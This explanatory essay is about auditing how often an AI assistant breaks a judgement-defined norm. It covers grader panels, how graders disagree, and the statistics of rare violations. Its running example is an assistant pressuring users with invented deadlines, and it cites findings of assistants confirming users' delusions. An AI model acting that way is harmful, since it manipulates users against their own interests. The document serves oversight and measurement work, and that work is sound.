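# Estimating how often an AI system breaks a norm that only graders can recognise

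## What a grader-defined violation rate is and why it is hard to measure

Developers set norms for how their AI systems should behave, and auditors want to know how often a system breaks them. Some norms have no written test that determines whether a conversation violates them. Instead, graders, who may be people or models, decide by comparing the conversation with examples that have already been judged. The grader-defined violation rate is the share of conversations that these graders would call violations. The methods for estimating it come mostly from survey sampling and medical screening, and online platforms already use them to estimate how often users see content that breaks a policy.

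Suppose an AI assistant holds 1,000,000 conversations in a month. Its developer wants it never to pressure a user into a decision, but defines pressure only by 60 exemplars, conversations already judged to be violations or acceptable. Five graders, who may be people or models, study the exemplars and then judge new conversations. Violations occur in about one conversation in a thousand, but the auditor does not know this rate and has to estimate it.

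Rates of this size are realistic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. The classifier flagged 0.076% of them for severe "reality distortion potential", for instance when the assistant confirms a user's delusion. At a service with 100 million conversations a day, the same rate would mean 76,000 such conversations daily.

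### Norms that code can check and norms that need judgement

By contrast, if an operator forbids a coding agent to write to a certain folder, a script can search the agent's log for violations. The script returns the same answer every time and can check every transcript from the month, so sampling is unnecessary. The script may have a bug or the log may omit some writes, but anyone can settle a dispute by pointing to a write that the script missed.

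Whether a message counts as pressure depends on more than its wording. Suppose the assistant tells a user that a fare goes up at midnight and that she should book tonight. This is useful information if the fare does go up, but pressure if the assistant invented the deadline. If she had asked the assistant an hour earlier to stop her dithering, two sensible graders may well disagree about whether it pressured her. A developer could count phrases like "last chance" exactly, but the count would include honest warnings and miss an assistant that politely brings up the same purchase six times.

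Developers leave conduct to judgement on purpose. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, that clear rules "make violations easier to identify" and that judgement is less predictable and harder for others to evaluate. They still generally prefer judgement, because rules often fail to anticipate every situation. They think firm rules make most sense where errors would have severe consequences, where individual judgement may not be robust enough, or where flexibility would invite manipulation. One of the document's defaults forbids Claude to manipulate users against their own interests, and gives "creating false urgency" as an example. This is close to the norm against pressure, and a grader has to decide which urgency is false.

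Examples can partly take the place of a definition. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), examples in the company's public specification of model behaviour usually pair a compliant response with a violating one, often for a hard prompt near a decision boundary. OpenAI keeps the number of examples fairly small and picks the most informative. The Model Spec also has written principles around its examples. The norm against pressure has 60 exemplar conversations but no such principles, so graders have to extrapolate from the exemplars to judge the rest of the month's conversations.

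### The quantities in the audit

Suppose the auditor has, besides the panel, one model grader that is cheap enough to run on the whole month's output. The figures below are what an all-knowing observer would record.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Case | The unit that graders judge | One conversation, out of 1,000,000 |
| Verdict | One grader's yes or no on one case | Five verdicts for each conversation that the panel reads |
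| Reference verdict | The verdict that the audit treats as settling a case | "Violation" if at least three of the five graders say yes |
| Violation rate | The share of all cases whose reference verdict is "violation" | 1,000 of 1,000,000, or 0.1% |
| Sensitivity | The share of true violations, by the reference verdict, that a grader flags | The model grader flags 800 of the 1,000, or 80% |
| False positive rate | The share of non-violations that a grader flags | The model grader flags 1,998 of 999,000, or 0.2% |
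| Apparent rate | The share of all cases that a grader flags, before any correction | 2,798 of 1,000,000, or about 0.28% |
| Confidence bound | A limit from a method that, over repeated samples, fails to cover the true value at most a stated share of the time | An upper bound of about 0.26% at 95% confidence, if the panel finds 3 violations in a random sample of 3,000 |

The violation rate here is the hypothetical share that the panel would call violations if it read everything. That would take 5,000,000 verdicts, which no one is going to pay for. A majority of five is also only one possible reference verdict, and other ways of handling disagreement give other true rates. Meta, for example, which publishes estimates of how often people view violating content on Facebook and Instagram, may have two people label the same item and a third break the tie.

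The 95% in a confidence bound describes how reliable the method is. If an auditor drew a fresh sample every month and computed the bound the same way, the bound would be too low in at most one month out of twenty in the long run. The auditor can't tell whether this month's bound is too low.

The seemingly clerical choice of what to count as a case can change the rate substantially. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives an initial estimate that about 0.07% of users active in a week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Both figures describe the same phenomenon on the same service, but they differ by a factor of seven because one is a share of users and the other is a share of messages. Meta counts views rather than posts because a violating post might reach a million people or nobody.

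The rate also depends on which conversations are counted. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for disempowerment (the broader category that includes reality distortion) in under 1% of software development conversations, which made up roughly 40% of their data, and in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. If coding made up 40% of the month in the running example and contained almost no pressure, an auditor who left it out would report about 0.17% instead of 0.1%, even though the assistant's behaviour was the same.

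### Three sources of uncertainty

Suppose an auditor estimates a violation rate of 0.1% one month and 0.2% the next. The assistant may have become pushier, but the second sample may also have included more violations by chance, or the graders may have raised more false flags or started to interpret "pressure" more broadly. The auditor has to distinguish between these explanations.

These three sources of uncertainty need separating because they have different remedies. Judging more conversations reduces only sampling error. If the model grader reads the whole month, there is no sampling error, but its apparent rate is still nearly three times the violation rate. Grader error means departure from the reference verdict, so the auditor can measure it by having the panel judge some of the same conversations. Doubt about the meaning of the norm is doubt about the reference verdict itself. More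 panel verdicts can't remove it, because the doubt is about whether this panel, with these exemplars, is right about what counts as a violation.

Published intervals often account only for sampling error. Sharma and colleagues report signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, with a 95% interval from 0.045% to 0.052%. That interval reflects only the chance involved in sampling 1.5 million conversations. It makes no allowance for errors in their screening step, which is meant to discard irrelevant conversations before the main classifier runs but also loses around a tenth of those with a moderate or severe rating on any of their measures. The researchers warn against reading their figures as high-precision estimates.

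Grader error is hard to separate from disagreement about what the norm means. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest in which a language model labels a daily sample of content. When specialists review the model's false positives, they typically find content that nearly violates the policy and rarely anything plainly harmless. Pinterest can call these labels errors because it has a written policy to check them against. When a norm is defined only by exemplars, flagging a borderline conversation might be a grader's mistake or a fair reading of the norm that the panel doesn't share.

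### What rarity does to each of them

All of this would be a nuisance at a violation rate of 30%. At 0.1% it can swamp the result.

Chance alone can make estimates of a rare violation's rate differ widely. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a violation, a random sample of 3,000 conversations contains three violations on average. If many auditors each drew such a sample, about one in five would find at most one violation, and nearly as many would find five or more. The second group's estimates would be at least five times the first group's, even if no auditor had made a mistake. At a rate of 30%, a sample of the same size would contain about 900 violations, and 95% of samples would have a count within 50 or so of that. For violations that people view very infrequently, Meta publishes only an upper limit instead of an estimate.

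Grader error is a bigger problem when violations are rare. In the example, non-violations outnumber violations by 999 to 1, so a model grader that wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in 500 still produces 1,998 false flags, compared with 800 true ones. Dobi and colleagues calculate that at a prevalence of 0.1%, even a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags false. OpenAI illustrates the same problem with a medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Rarity also makes the grader's sensitivity hard to estimate, since a random sample of 3,000 conversations contains only about three violations on which to check whether the grader catches them.

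The meaning of the norm is, I think it is fair to say, where intuition fails most badly.

Suppose another 2,000 conversations in the month would get exactly two yes verdicts out of five, so the majority rule counts them as acceptable. If one more grader on each read the norm slightly more broadly and voted yes, the violation rate would rise from 0.1% to 0.3%, even though the conversations were unchanged. At a base rate of 30%, the same 2,000 conversations would raise the rate to 30.2%, a change that would be easy to miss.

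The severity scale used by Sharma and colleagues gives a sense of how large such shifts can be with real data. An assistant that "validates questionable beliefs" is rated moderate, and one that confirms delusional beliefs is rated severe. Their closer analysis of reality distortion covers 7,200 conversations rated moderate or severe. If these all come from the same 1.5 million conversations, counting moderate cases as well as severe ones raises the rate about sixfold, from 0.076% to 0.48%. The classifier's validation does not rule out such a shift. Over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of the human rating, but that would also be true of a classifier that rated every moderate case severe.

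An auditor also can't count on experts to agree on what counts as a violation. When clinicians scored model responses to serious mental health situations for OpenAI, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Those conversations were difficult, and agreement would surely be higher on ordinary ones. But when violations are rare, the measured rate depends on how graders score the difficult conversations.

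The main source of variation in the estimate depends on the size of the audit. Pinterest labels tens of thousands of items a day for a single policy, and Dobi and colleagues find that daily swings there often come less from sampling than from the quality of labelling decisions and changes in the mix of topics. More labels do not help when decision quality is the limit. An auditor with 3,000 panel judgements also has to account for sampling error.

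The auditor therefore first defines the case and the population, then decides whose combined verdict counts as the reference. The next step is to set up the graders and measure how noisy they are. This comes before choosing how to draw the sample because the sample size depends on both the violation rate and the noise. The last steps are to correct for the graders' errors, check that the graders have not changed during the audit, and compute the bound.

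## Deciding what counts as the true rate when graders disagree

Suppose the panel reads 10,000 of the month's conversations, which we treat as the whole population to exclude sampling error. All five graders flag 4 of them, three graders flag another 6, only one grader flags another 100, and nobody flags the rest. Even with every verdict, the auditor can't determine the violation rate without a rule for combining five votes into one reference verdict. The rate is 0.04% if all five graders must agree, 0.1% if a majority is enough, and 1.1% if a single flag is enough.

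Choosing that rule means choosing the estimand, the statistician's word for the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate.

### Seven definitions applied to the same votes

In the formulas below, N is the number of cases, sᵢ is the number of panel members who flag case i, and #{…} is the number of cases that meet the condition in braces.

| Definition of the true rate | Formula | Rate in the 10,000 cases |
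|---|---|---|
| Unanimity of the panel | #{sᵢ = 5} / N | 4 / 10,000 = 0.04% |
| Majority of the panel | #{sᵢ ≥ 3} / N | 10 / 10,000 = 0.10% |
| Average share of graders who flag | Σ sᵢ / (5N) | 138 / 50,000 = 0.28% |
| Any single flag | #{sᵢ ≥ 1} / N | 110 / 10,000 = 1.1% |
| Majority of the population behind the panel | #{pᵢ > ½} / N, where pᵢ is the share of that population who would flag case i | Five votes per case don't settle it |
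| An expert's ruling after discussion | #{eᵢ = 1} / N, where eᵢ is 1 if the expert rules case i a violation | Requires the rulings |
| A hidden fact that graders report with error | #{zᵢ = 1} / N, where zᵢ is 1 if case i really is a violation; a grader flags true violations at a rate equal to her sensitivity and other cases at her false positive rate | Depends on the error rates |

Over the full month, the first four definitions would give 400, 1,000, 2,760 and 11,000 violations.

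Adding a grader can only raise the any-flag rate and can only lower the unanimous rate, so neither figure means much unless the auditor states how many graders voted. The average share has the same expected value for five graders as for fifty, if the auditor draws them at random from the same population. But 100 of the 138 flags here are lone flags, so 72% of the average comes from conversations that four of the five graders consider acceptable.

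Rates from real labels can differ almost as widely. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) cite a study of about 24,000 tweets in which a majority of coders called 5% hate speech, while only 1.3% were called hate speech unanimously. The labelling service reported 92% agreement on the same data. Agreement looks high whenever nearly everything is harmless. In the 10,000 conversations, two graders picked at random agree 99.6% of the time, yet the highest of the four rates is more than 27 times the lowest.

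### When a dissenting vote is a mistake

Whether the 100 lone flags are errors depends on what makes a conversation a violation.

Perhaps pressure is simply whatever most of the five graders would call pressure. A grader in the minority has then been outvoted, but she hasn't misreported anything, just as an appeal court judge can dissent without making an error of fact. Or perhaps there is a fact independent of the panel, which graders report more or less accurately. In the earlier example, whether the fare was going to go up at midnight didn't depend on the graders, and all five could be wrong if they believed the assistant.

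Many norms involve both questions of fact and questions of judgment. Whether the assistant invented a deadline is a matter of fact, but it is much harder to say the same of whether three honest reminders of a real deadline amount to pressure. When the auditor can look up a fact, such as the fare, it makes sense to give it to the graders and use their votes only for the questions it doesn't settle.

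If the estimand is a hidden fact, the majority vote is one way of guessing it, and not always the best. Suppose each of the five graders has the error rates of the model grader described earlier (80% sensitivity and a 0.2% false positive rate), their errors are independent, and one conversation in 1,000 is a violation. A conversation with one flag then has less than a 0.1% chance of being a violation, but a conversation with two flags has a 56% chance, even though most graders did not flag it. These figures depend heavily on the error rates and on independence, which any statistical model of a hidden truth has to assume or estimate.

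A vote can also be a mistake when the panel's verdict constitutes the norm. A tired grader may press the wrong button, or skim past the message in which the user asked for reminders. Gordon and colleagues therefore judge each vote against what they call the annotator's primary label, the answer she would give most often if she could judge the same item repeatedly without remembering her earlier answers. To estimate how often people depart from it, they use items that the same person labelled twice. If a grader departs from her primary label with probability f each time, she contradicts herself across two readings with probability r = 2f(1 − f). Solving for f gives

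f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.

Their main example is the Jigsaw data set, 1.8 million online comments that four to ten people each labelled as toxic or not. In one band of heavily contested comments, people contradicted themselves 29% of the time, which implies that about 18% of individual labels were slips. The average slip rate over the whole data set was about 12%. For a yes-or-no question, if p is the observed share of flags on an item and f is the slip rate, the researchers estimate the share of primary labels that are flags as (p − f) / (1 − 2f) and replace negative results with zero.

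Much of the disagreement remained after this correction. A classifier that always gave the majority's answer would score perfectly on the usual tests, but Gordon and colleagues found that it would catch only 49% of the stable "toxic" opinions, because the rest concerned comments that the majority considered acceptable. The majority's answer represents stable opinions much better on some other tasks. It matched 91% of them for recognising everyday objects in images and 99.7% for deciding which sense of a word a sentence uses. The correction is also only partial. On 577 comments that at least one person had labelled three or more times, it moved the measured accuracy only 27% of the way towards the figure the researchers got by using each person's most frequent answer.

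When violations are rare, applying the formula to one conversation at a time barely changes the estimate. If one of five graders flags a conversation, correcting for a slip rate of 0.2% lowers the share of flags from 20% to 19.9%. But slips alone could explain the 100 conversations with a single flag, since five graders who each wrongly flag one harmless conversation in 500 would produce about that many. The auditor can test this with little extra work by mixing the 100 conversations into the graders' later work. If the flags were slips, nearly all of them should disappear on a second reading.

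If one grader raised most of the disputed flags and raises them again on rereading, she probably reads the norm more broadly than her colleagues do. *Skewed Score*, a statistical framework on the website of the UK AI Security Institute, models scores as a function of both the grader and the item, which can help reveal such patterns. A verdict that stays the same on rereading may still be wrong, because a grader who always overlooks polite forms of pressure will overlook them the second time too.

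The majority rule protects well against independent slips. If each grader slips once in 500 conversations, three graders would wrongly flag the same harmless conversation less than once in the month's million conversations. Slips affect the any-flag rate far more, and could account for almost all of it.

### Five graders and the population behind them

A developer may say "five graders" and mean "people in general". The two can give different rates even if the auditor picks the five at random. When a share p of the population would flag a conversation, a random panel of five reaches a majority with probability

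10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

The panel has a 6% chance of flagging a conversation that a fifth of the population would flag, and a 32% chance of flagging one that two-fifths would flag. It can also miss conversations that most people would flag. When violations are rare, the two kinds of error are unlikely to cancel, because mildly objectionable conversations usually outnumber clear violations.

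Suppose that in a new set of 10,000 conversations, 90% of the population would flag 7, 20% would flag another 50, and nobody would flag the rest. If a violation is a conversation that most of the population would flag, the rate is 0.07%. Random panels of five, deciding by majority vote, would flag about 10 conversations on average, or 0.10%, and about three of those would be conversations that 80% of the population wouldn't flag. Reading more conversations doesn't remove this gap, because the auditor is estimating how often a panel of five would flag a conversation, not how often most of the population would.

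A fixed panel has its own leaning, and replacing one member can change the rate. Suppose that in the original votes, the same three graders cast all 18 flags on the six conversations with three flags. If one of them leaves and her replacement reads "pressure" narrowly and flags none of the six, the majority rate falls from 0.10% to 0.04%. Suppose instead that one of the other two leaves, having raised no lone flags, and the replacement flags all 100 lone-flag conversations. The majority rate stays at 0.10%, since two flags out of five are not a majority, but the average share rises from 0.28% to 0.48%.

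*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) shows how much it matters who judges. For one part of the data set, 123 people in the United States each judged the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. They answered 16 questions about each conversation, and a yes to any of them counted as "unsafe". The researchers excluded 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Separately, a trust and safety expert labelled each conversation, and a pool of five experts verified the label.

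The expert label and the crowd majority differed on 34% of the conversations. Only the expert said "unsafe" on 30%, and only the crowd did on 4%, so the unsafe rate was 26 percentage points higher under the expert's labels. The researchers had deliberately chosen difficult conversations, about half of them already labelled unsafe, so a gap of this size wouldn't carry over to ordinary traffic. The direction of the gap still matters to anyone considering a crowd majority as a cheap substitute for an expert.

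The crowd may have missed a lot of harm, or the experts, who also write the guidelines for raters, may have applied a policy that the crowd didn't share. Aroyo and colleagues say that separating sincere disagreement from rater error, poor task design and low-quality items needs more work. They also found that agreement within racial and ethnic groups varied, with Latine raters agreeing most on one measure and white raters on two others. An auditor who wants the population's judgement therefore has to say which population, and a panel of five is too small to represent many groups.

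Experts disagree too, as OpenAI's clinicians did, so the auditor still has to choose whose judgement counts. Gordon and colleagues cite research on a popular Reddit forum whose moderators disagreed on 29% of removed posts. Discussion can help when people disagree because one of them overlooked something. When they disagree about what should count as pressure, the ruling may depend on who took part in the discussion.

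### Is disagreement something to remove?

Researchers commonly collect several labels per item, combine them into one and treat the result as the truth. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) traces disagreement to the annotator, the data and the context, and calls attempts to minimise disagreement and "fix" data sets a gross oversimplification. Perspectivists treat disagreement as information worth keeping. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that capturing disagreement can improve a model's performance and reveal minority views.

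A platform must either remove a comment or leave it up, even if it knows accurately that 40% of people object. For this reason, Gordon and colleagues score single decisions against many people's opinions instead of asking models to predict the spread. An auditor has much less reason to settle each conversation with a yes or no, because a violation rate is an average over a million conversations and can be calculated without doing so.

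Better instructions sometimes remove the disagreement, but Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which giving annotators a definition of hate speech did little to improve their agreement. The purpose of the labels also matters. Röttger and colleagues distinguish between labelling that records people's varied beliefs and labelling that holds everyone to one belief set out in guidelines. A developer with a norm against pressure presumably wants the second kind, and has only 60 exemplars to achieve it with.

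More detailed instructions may also change the quantity being measured. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Judging facts, judging norms*. They invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet policy for apartment buildings and rules for online comments, and collected 2,000 images or texts for each. For every item, 20 people who had not seen any rule answered questions about three features, such as whether a meal was high in sugar. The researchers recorded a violation if a person said any of the features was present. Another 20 people saw the rule, which prohibited exactly those features, and said whether the item broke it.

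The feature questions produced more violations in all four settings, although the two procedures should logically give the same answer. The share of people finding a violation differed by an average of under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. The gap persisted when the researchers told the first group about the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. The two procedures gave significantly different verdicts on 63% of the meals that people found hard to agree on.

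The researchers suggest that people who judge a violation give the benefit of the doubt, perhaps because a false accusation, unlike a wrong description, harms someone. They don't regard this as an error, and argue that a system meant to judge violations should learn from direct judgements of violation. All their participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and the rules were fictional, so the gap could well differ in size for trained graders and conversations with an assistant. Still, on this evidence, an auditor who tried to make graders more consistent with a checklist (did the assistant mention a deadline, did it repeat the offer?) and counted any yes as a violation would probably get a higher rate.

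All of this assumes that each grader has one answer to give. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) that a single grader may find both answers reasonable because the instructions allow more than one reading. If the form offers only yes and no, she has to pick one, and the auditor can't see that she found both reasonable.

Suppose 30% of a population consider a conversation clearly a violation, 30% consider it clearly acceptable, and 40% think either reading is fair. If everyone must answer yes or no to whether it is a violation, the share who say yes could be anything from 30% to 70%, depending on how the undecided people answer. The majority verdict could therefore change without anyone changing their mind about the conversation. Guerdan and colleagues prove that we can't tell from yes-or-no answers alone how many people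 were undecided, because infinitely many mixtures of opinion fit the same answers.

Guerdan and colleagues propose letting graders select every answer they find reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions for its use. The rate can then be the share of cases in which at least a chosen fraction of graders include "violation" among the reasonable answers. They report that, in experiments with 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial language models, model graders chosen for agreeing with people who had to pick a single answer performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using the fuller answers.

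The evidence is strongest for the models, which answered both kinds of question. The human data sets contained only forced choices, so the researchers simulated how people might have answered if they could have selected both options. How often human graders are torn about a norm like the one against pressure is still an open question, but the panel can find out for itself by answering both kinds of question on some of its items. In the experiments, 100 such items were enough to do nearly as well as with complete information.

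### Matching the definition to the use

Guerdan and colleagues would let whoever uses the ratings decide how to treat cases with two reasonable readings. A content moderator, for instance, may want to filter out everything that is toxic on any reasonable reading. By the same reasoning, whoever uses the estimated rate should choose the estimand.

To check whether a new version of the assistant is pushier than the last, a developer can compare the average share of graders who flag each conversation, as long as the same graders judge both versions. Grading mistakes then add roughly the same amount to both rates, so they have little effect on the difference. The average also rises when conversations go from one flag to two, a change that a majority vote would not show.

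If the developer wants to tell the public that users seldom feel pressured, the relevant population is the users. Five trained graders represent them poorly, and the graders' majority verdict is a poor estimate of the users' average judgement. Gordon and colleagues warn that unrepresentative graders can distort results more when an analysis keeps minority opinions, because a majority vote can hide some differences between groups.

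When a contract fines the developer for each violation, both sides have a reason to prefer unanimity, or an expert's ruling after discussion, because a false accusation costs money. For conduct that could cause serious harm, a single flag is a sensible trigger for a closer look, but the any-flag rate would be a bad headline figure if most flags are grader mistakes. The auditor can instead report the share of conversations in which an expert confirmed a flagged violation, and note that the expert never saw the unflagged conversations. How often the assistant invents deadlines is a question of fact, so the auditor should look for fare records before asking graders to vote.

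Whatever the use, the auditor should choose the definition before seeing the votes. The rate ranges from 0.04% to 1.1% depending on the definition, so anyone who chooses it afterwards can largely determine the result. Keeping each grader's verdicts lets a reader who prefers another definition recalculate the rate.

In the running example, the developer defined pressure by its exemplars and its panel, so the natural estimand is the rate at which a majority of that panel would find pressure. If the developer later asks how many of its users would feel pressured, the auditor will need verdicts from users.

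## Setting up the graders and measuring their noise

The majority verdict of five graders is a useful reference only if the graders understand the norm, judge separately and would give much the same verdicts on another day. The auditor can arrange some of this in advance and has to measure the rest.

### A grading procedure

For the norm against pressure, the auditor could proceed as follows.

1. Choose five graders who had no part in building the assistant. If some are models, prefer ones unrelated to the assistant, because *Skewed Score*, the UK AI Security Institute's framework, cites evidence that model graders favour their own model's output.
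2. Before anyone studies the 60 exemplars, set aside 20 of them, half violations and half acceptable. Teach the norm with the other 40.
3. Have each grader judge the 20 unseen exemplars.
4. Remove the assistant's name, its version and any earlier flag from the month's conversations, and shuffle them.
5. Have each grader work alone and answer "violation", "not a violation" or "cannot tell", with a sentence of explanation.
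6. Let the graders discuss disputed conversations only once all five verdicts are in, and keep the original verdicts beside any revised ones.

The test in step 3 is too coarse to estimate the error rates used in later calculations. A grader who catches all 10 unseen violations could still have a sensitivity as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. The test will, however, identify a grader who has misunderstood the norm.

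*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) describes a similar procedure for finding flaws in tests of AI agents. Five people graded transcripts from 0 (no evidence of a flaw) to 3 (a flaw that affects the result) and settled ambiguous cases together. Clear flaws were scarce, so the researchers also created some to use only while developing their model graders. They then stopped changing the graders and tested them on separate, natural transcripts. They judged that a usable estimate of sensitivity needs about 100 confirmed violations, but struggled to find that many.

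Their procedure differs from the one above in that the people grading the test transcripts could see what the model graders had written. This probably helped them find flaws they would otherwise have missed, but it may also have drawn their grades towards the models'. An auditor can get the same help without this bias by having each grader give a verdict before seeing what the models wrote, then recording whether she changes it afterwards.

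Graders answer "cannot tell" when they lack the information to judge, such as whether a fare really went up at midnight. The auditor has to decide beforehand how to count these answers, because they could easily outnumber the violations.

### Judging the same conversation twice

The simplest measure of noise is how often a grader contradicts her first verdict when she rereads a conversation. The formula given earlier converts this into a slip rate. It is better to have her reread everything she flagged, plus a random batch of what she didn't, without telling her which is which. A random batch of all conversations is a poor test because she will say no to nearly everything both times.

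Consistency is easy to mistake for accuracy, especially with models. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 2,377 student essays at least three times each. Averaging a model's repeated scores made them more stable but no closer to human accuracy. The average gap between the harshest and most lenient models was 219 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000, even though all 12 correlated about equally well with human scores (between 0.47 and 0.56). A constant difference in strictness changes the estimated violation rate without changing the correlation.

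### Agreement when almost everything is harmless

The usual way to compare two graders is to count how often they agree. Cohen's kappa adjusts that figure for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two graders would reach if each kept her own flag rate but flagged at random. A third measure looks at violations alone. If two graders both flag a cases, and only one of them flags another b, their agreement on violations is 2a / (2a + b).

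The table applies all three to hypothetical graders, each compared with the panel's majority on 1,000,000 conversations.

| Grader | Violations caught | False flags | Overall agreement | Kappa | Agreement on violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags anything | 0 of 1,000 | 0 | 99.90% | 0 | 0% |
| Very cautious | 266 of 1,000 | 0 | 99.93% | 0.42 | 42% |
| The model grader of the running example | 800 of 1,000 | 1,998 | 99.78% | 0.42 | 42% |
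| The same model grader, if 30% of conversations were violations | 240,000 of 300,000 | 1,400 | 93.86% | 0.85 | 89% |

Measured by overall agreement, the model grader does worse than a grader who never flags anything. Kappa reverses that ranking, but it is the same for a grader who misses nearly three-quarters of violations and one who catches 80% but raises about five false flags for every two true ones. The model grader's kappa also doubles when violations become common, even though its error rates stay the same. A grader can therefore look much better on a benchmark with many violations than it will be on ordinary traffic.

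Agreement on violations is easier to interpret than kappa, but at these rates the two are almost equal and have the same weaknesses. The auditor should separately report the share of the panel's violations that the grader flagged (27% for the cautious grader, 80% for the model) and the share of the grader's flags that the panel confirmed (100% and 29%).

In Mohl and colleagues' results, for example, GPT-5.4 detected ambiguous answer formats with 93% accuracy and a weighted kappa of 0.74, the best of any method they tried for that flaw. Yet it caught only about 25% of the flaws (95% interval 13% to 51%). Weighted kappa penalises near misses on the 0-to-3 scale only lightly, but a transcript that people grade 2 and the model grades 1 is a missed violation.

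### Separating strict graders from erratic ones

Low agreement can mean that graders are careless or that some are consistently stricter than others. *Skewed Score* separates these by fitting a regression to the individual scores. Adapted to yes-or-no verdicts, the model is

log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = m + gⱼ + cᵢ + hᵢⱼ,

where pᵢⱼ is the probability that grader j flags conversation i. The overall tendency to flag is m, gⱼ is how much more readily grader j flags than the average grader, cᵢ is how much conversation i looks like a violation to everyone, and hᵢⱼ is grader j's particular reaction to conversation i. If gⱼ is 0.7, the grader's odds of flagging are twice the average, which would take a false positive rate of 0.2% to about 0.4%.

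The framework can draw each gⱼ from one of two distributions, one for human graders and one for models. This shows whether models as a group are stricter than people, and it keeps estimates for graders with few verdicts from being extreme. Adding a term for each pairing of grader and assistant can reveal a grader that favours its own model.

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among any number of graders. In one worked example, it was below zero but rose substantially after the researchers subtracted each grader's estimated strictness, so most of the disagreement had come from consistent differences in strictness. An auditor who found this would review the exemplars with the strict graders instead of asking everyone to read more carefully.

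All the data in these examples are simulated, and the scores run from 1 to 10, so each score carries far more information than a yes-or-no judgment that is rarely yes. In an audit of 3,000 conversations with a few dozen flags, the auditor could estimate only roughly which graders flag more readily. If each grader judges each conversation once, the auditor also can't tell hᵢⱼ from a slip, so the repeat readings are necessary here too.

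### What a panel gains from independent mistakes

Suppose each of five graders wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, and their mistakes are independent. The probability that at least one of them flags a given harmless conversation is

1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%.

The probability that three or more do is

10(0.01)³(0.99)² + 5(0.01)⁴(0.99) + (0.01)⁵ ≈ 0.001%.

Of the month's 999,000 harmless conversations, about 49,000 would get at least one flag, but only about 10 would get three. One grader working alone would wrongly flag 9,990, which is ten times the number of real violations.

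Majority voting also catches more violations than a single grader would, provided each grader catches more than half. With five independent graders, the majority catches 94% of violations if each grader catches 80%, but only 32% if each catches 40%.

### Shared mistakes

These gains disappear quickly if graders make the same mistakes. Suppose each grader still wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, but a tenth of those false flags are on conversations that all five wrongly flag, perhaps because they mention real deadlines that sound invented. Even if the other false flags are independent, the majority then wrongly flags about 1,000 conversations in the month instead of 10, and the measured violation rate would be double the true one.

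In that example the correlation between two graders' errors is only about 0.1. Researchers have found higher values among models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten model graders, made from five openly available models with two prompts each, on choosing the better of two responses. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent graders,

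n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of graders and ρ is the average correlation. Ten graders come to about 3.5. The formula describes how precisely the graders' average error rate is known, and the researchers caution that it doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

More capable models were more accurate but shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent graders. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent graders would.

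Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, got a similar result when nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, and the whole panel did no better than its best member. Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct and deliberately included many items that people dispute, so some of the shared errors may be cases where the models read the sentences the same way as each other but differently from most people.

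It is less clear whether choosing models from different companies helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially higher correlations between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Hossain and colleagues found hardly any difference among the most capable models, with correlations of 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Even a different type of grader may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model.

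Mixing strong and weak models reduced the overlap in Hossain and colleagues' data, where the correlation between the two groups was only 0.07. But a majority vote of the three strongest models was still more accurate than one of a mixed panel of eleven (93.3% against 91.5%), so a panel gains little from independent graders if they are often wrong.

None of these experiments involved rare violations, so their correlations may not hold for false flags at 1%. An auditor with a panel of models can check directly for correlated false flags by having people read the conversations that three or more models flagged. Human panels need checking too, because all five graders may overlook pressure to stop taking a medicine if every example of pressure in the training set concerns a purchase. The graders' written reasons can help reveal such a gap.

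### More verdicts or more conversations

Suppose the auditor can pay for 15,000 verdicts. That buys five verdicts on each of 3,000 conversations or one on each of 15,000.

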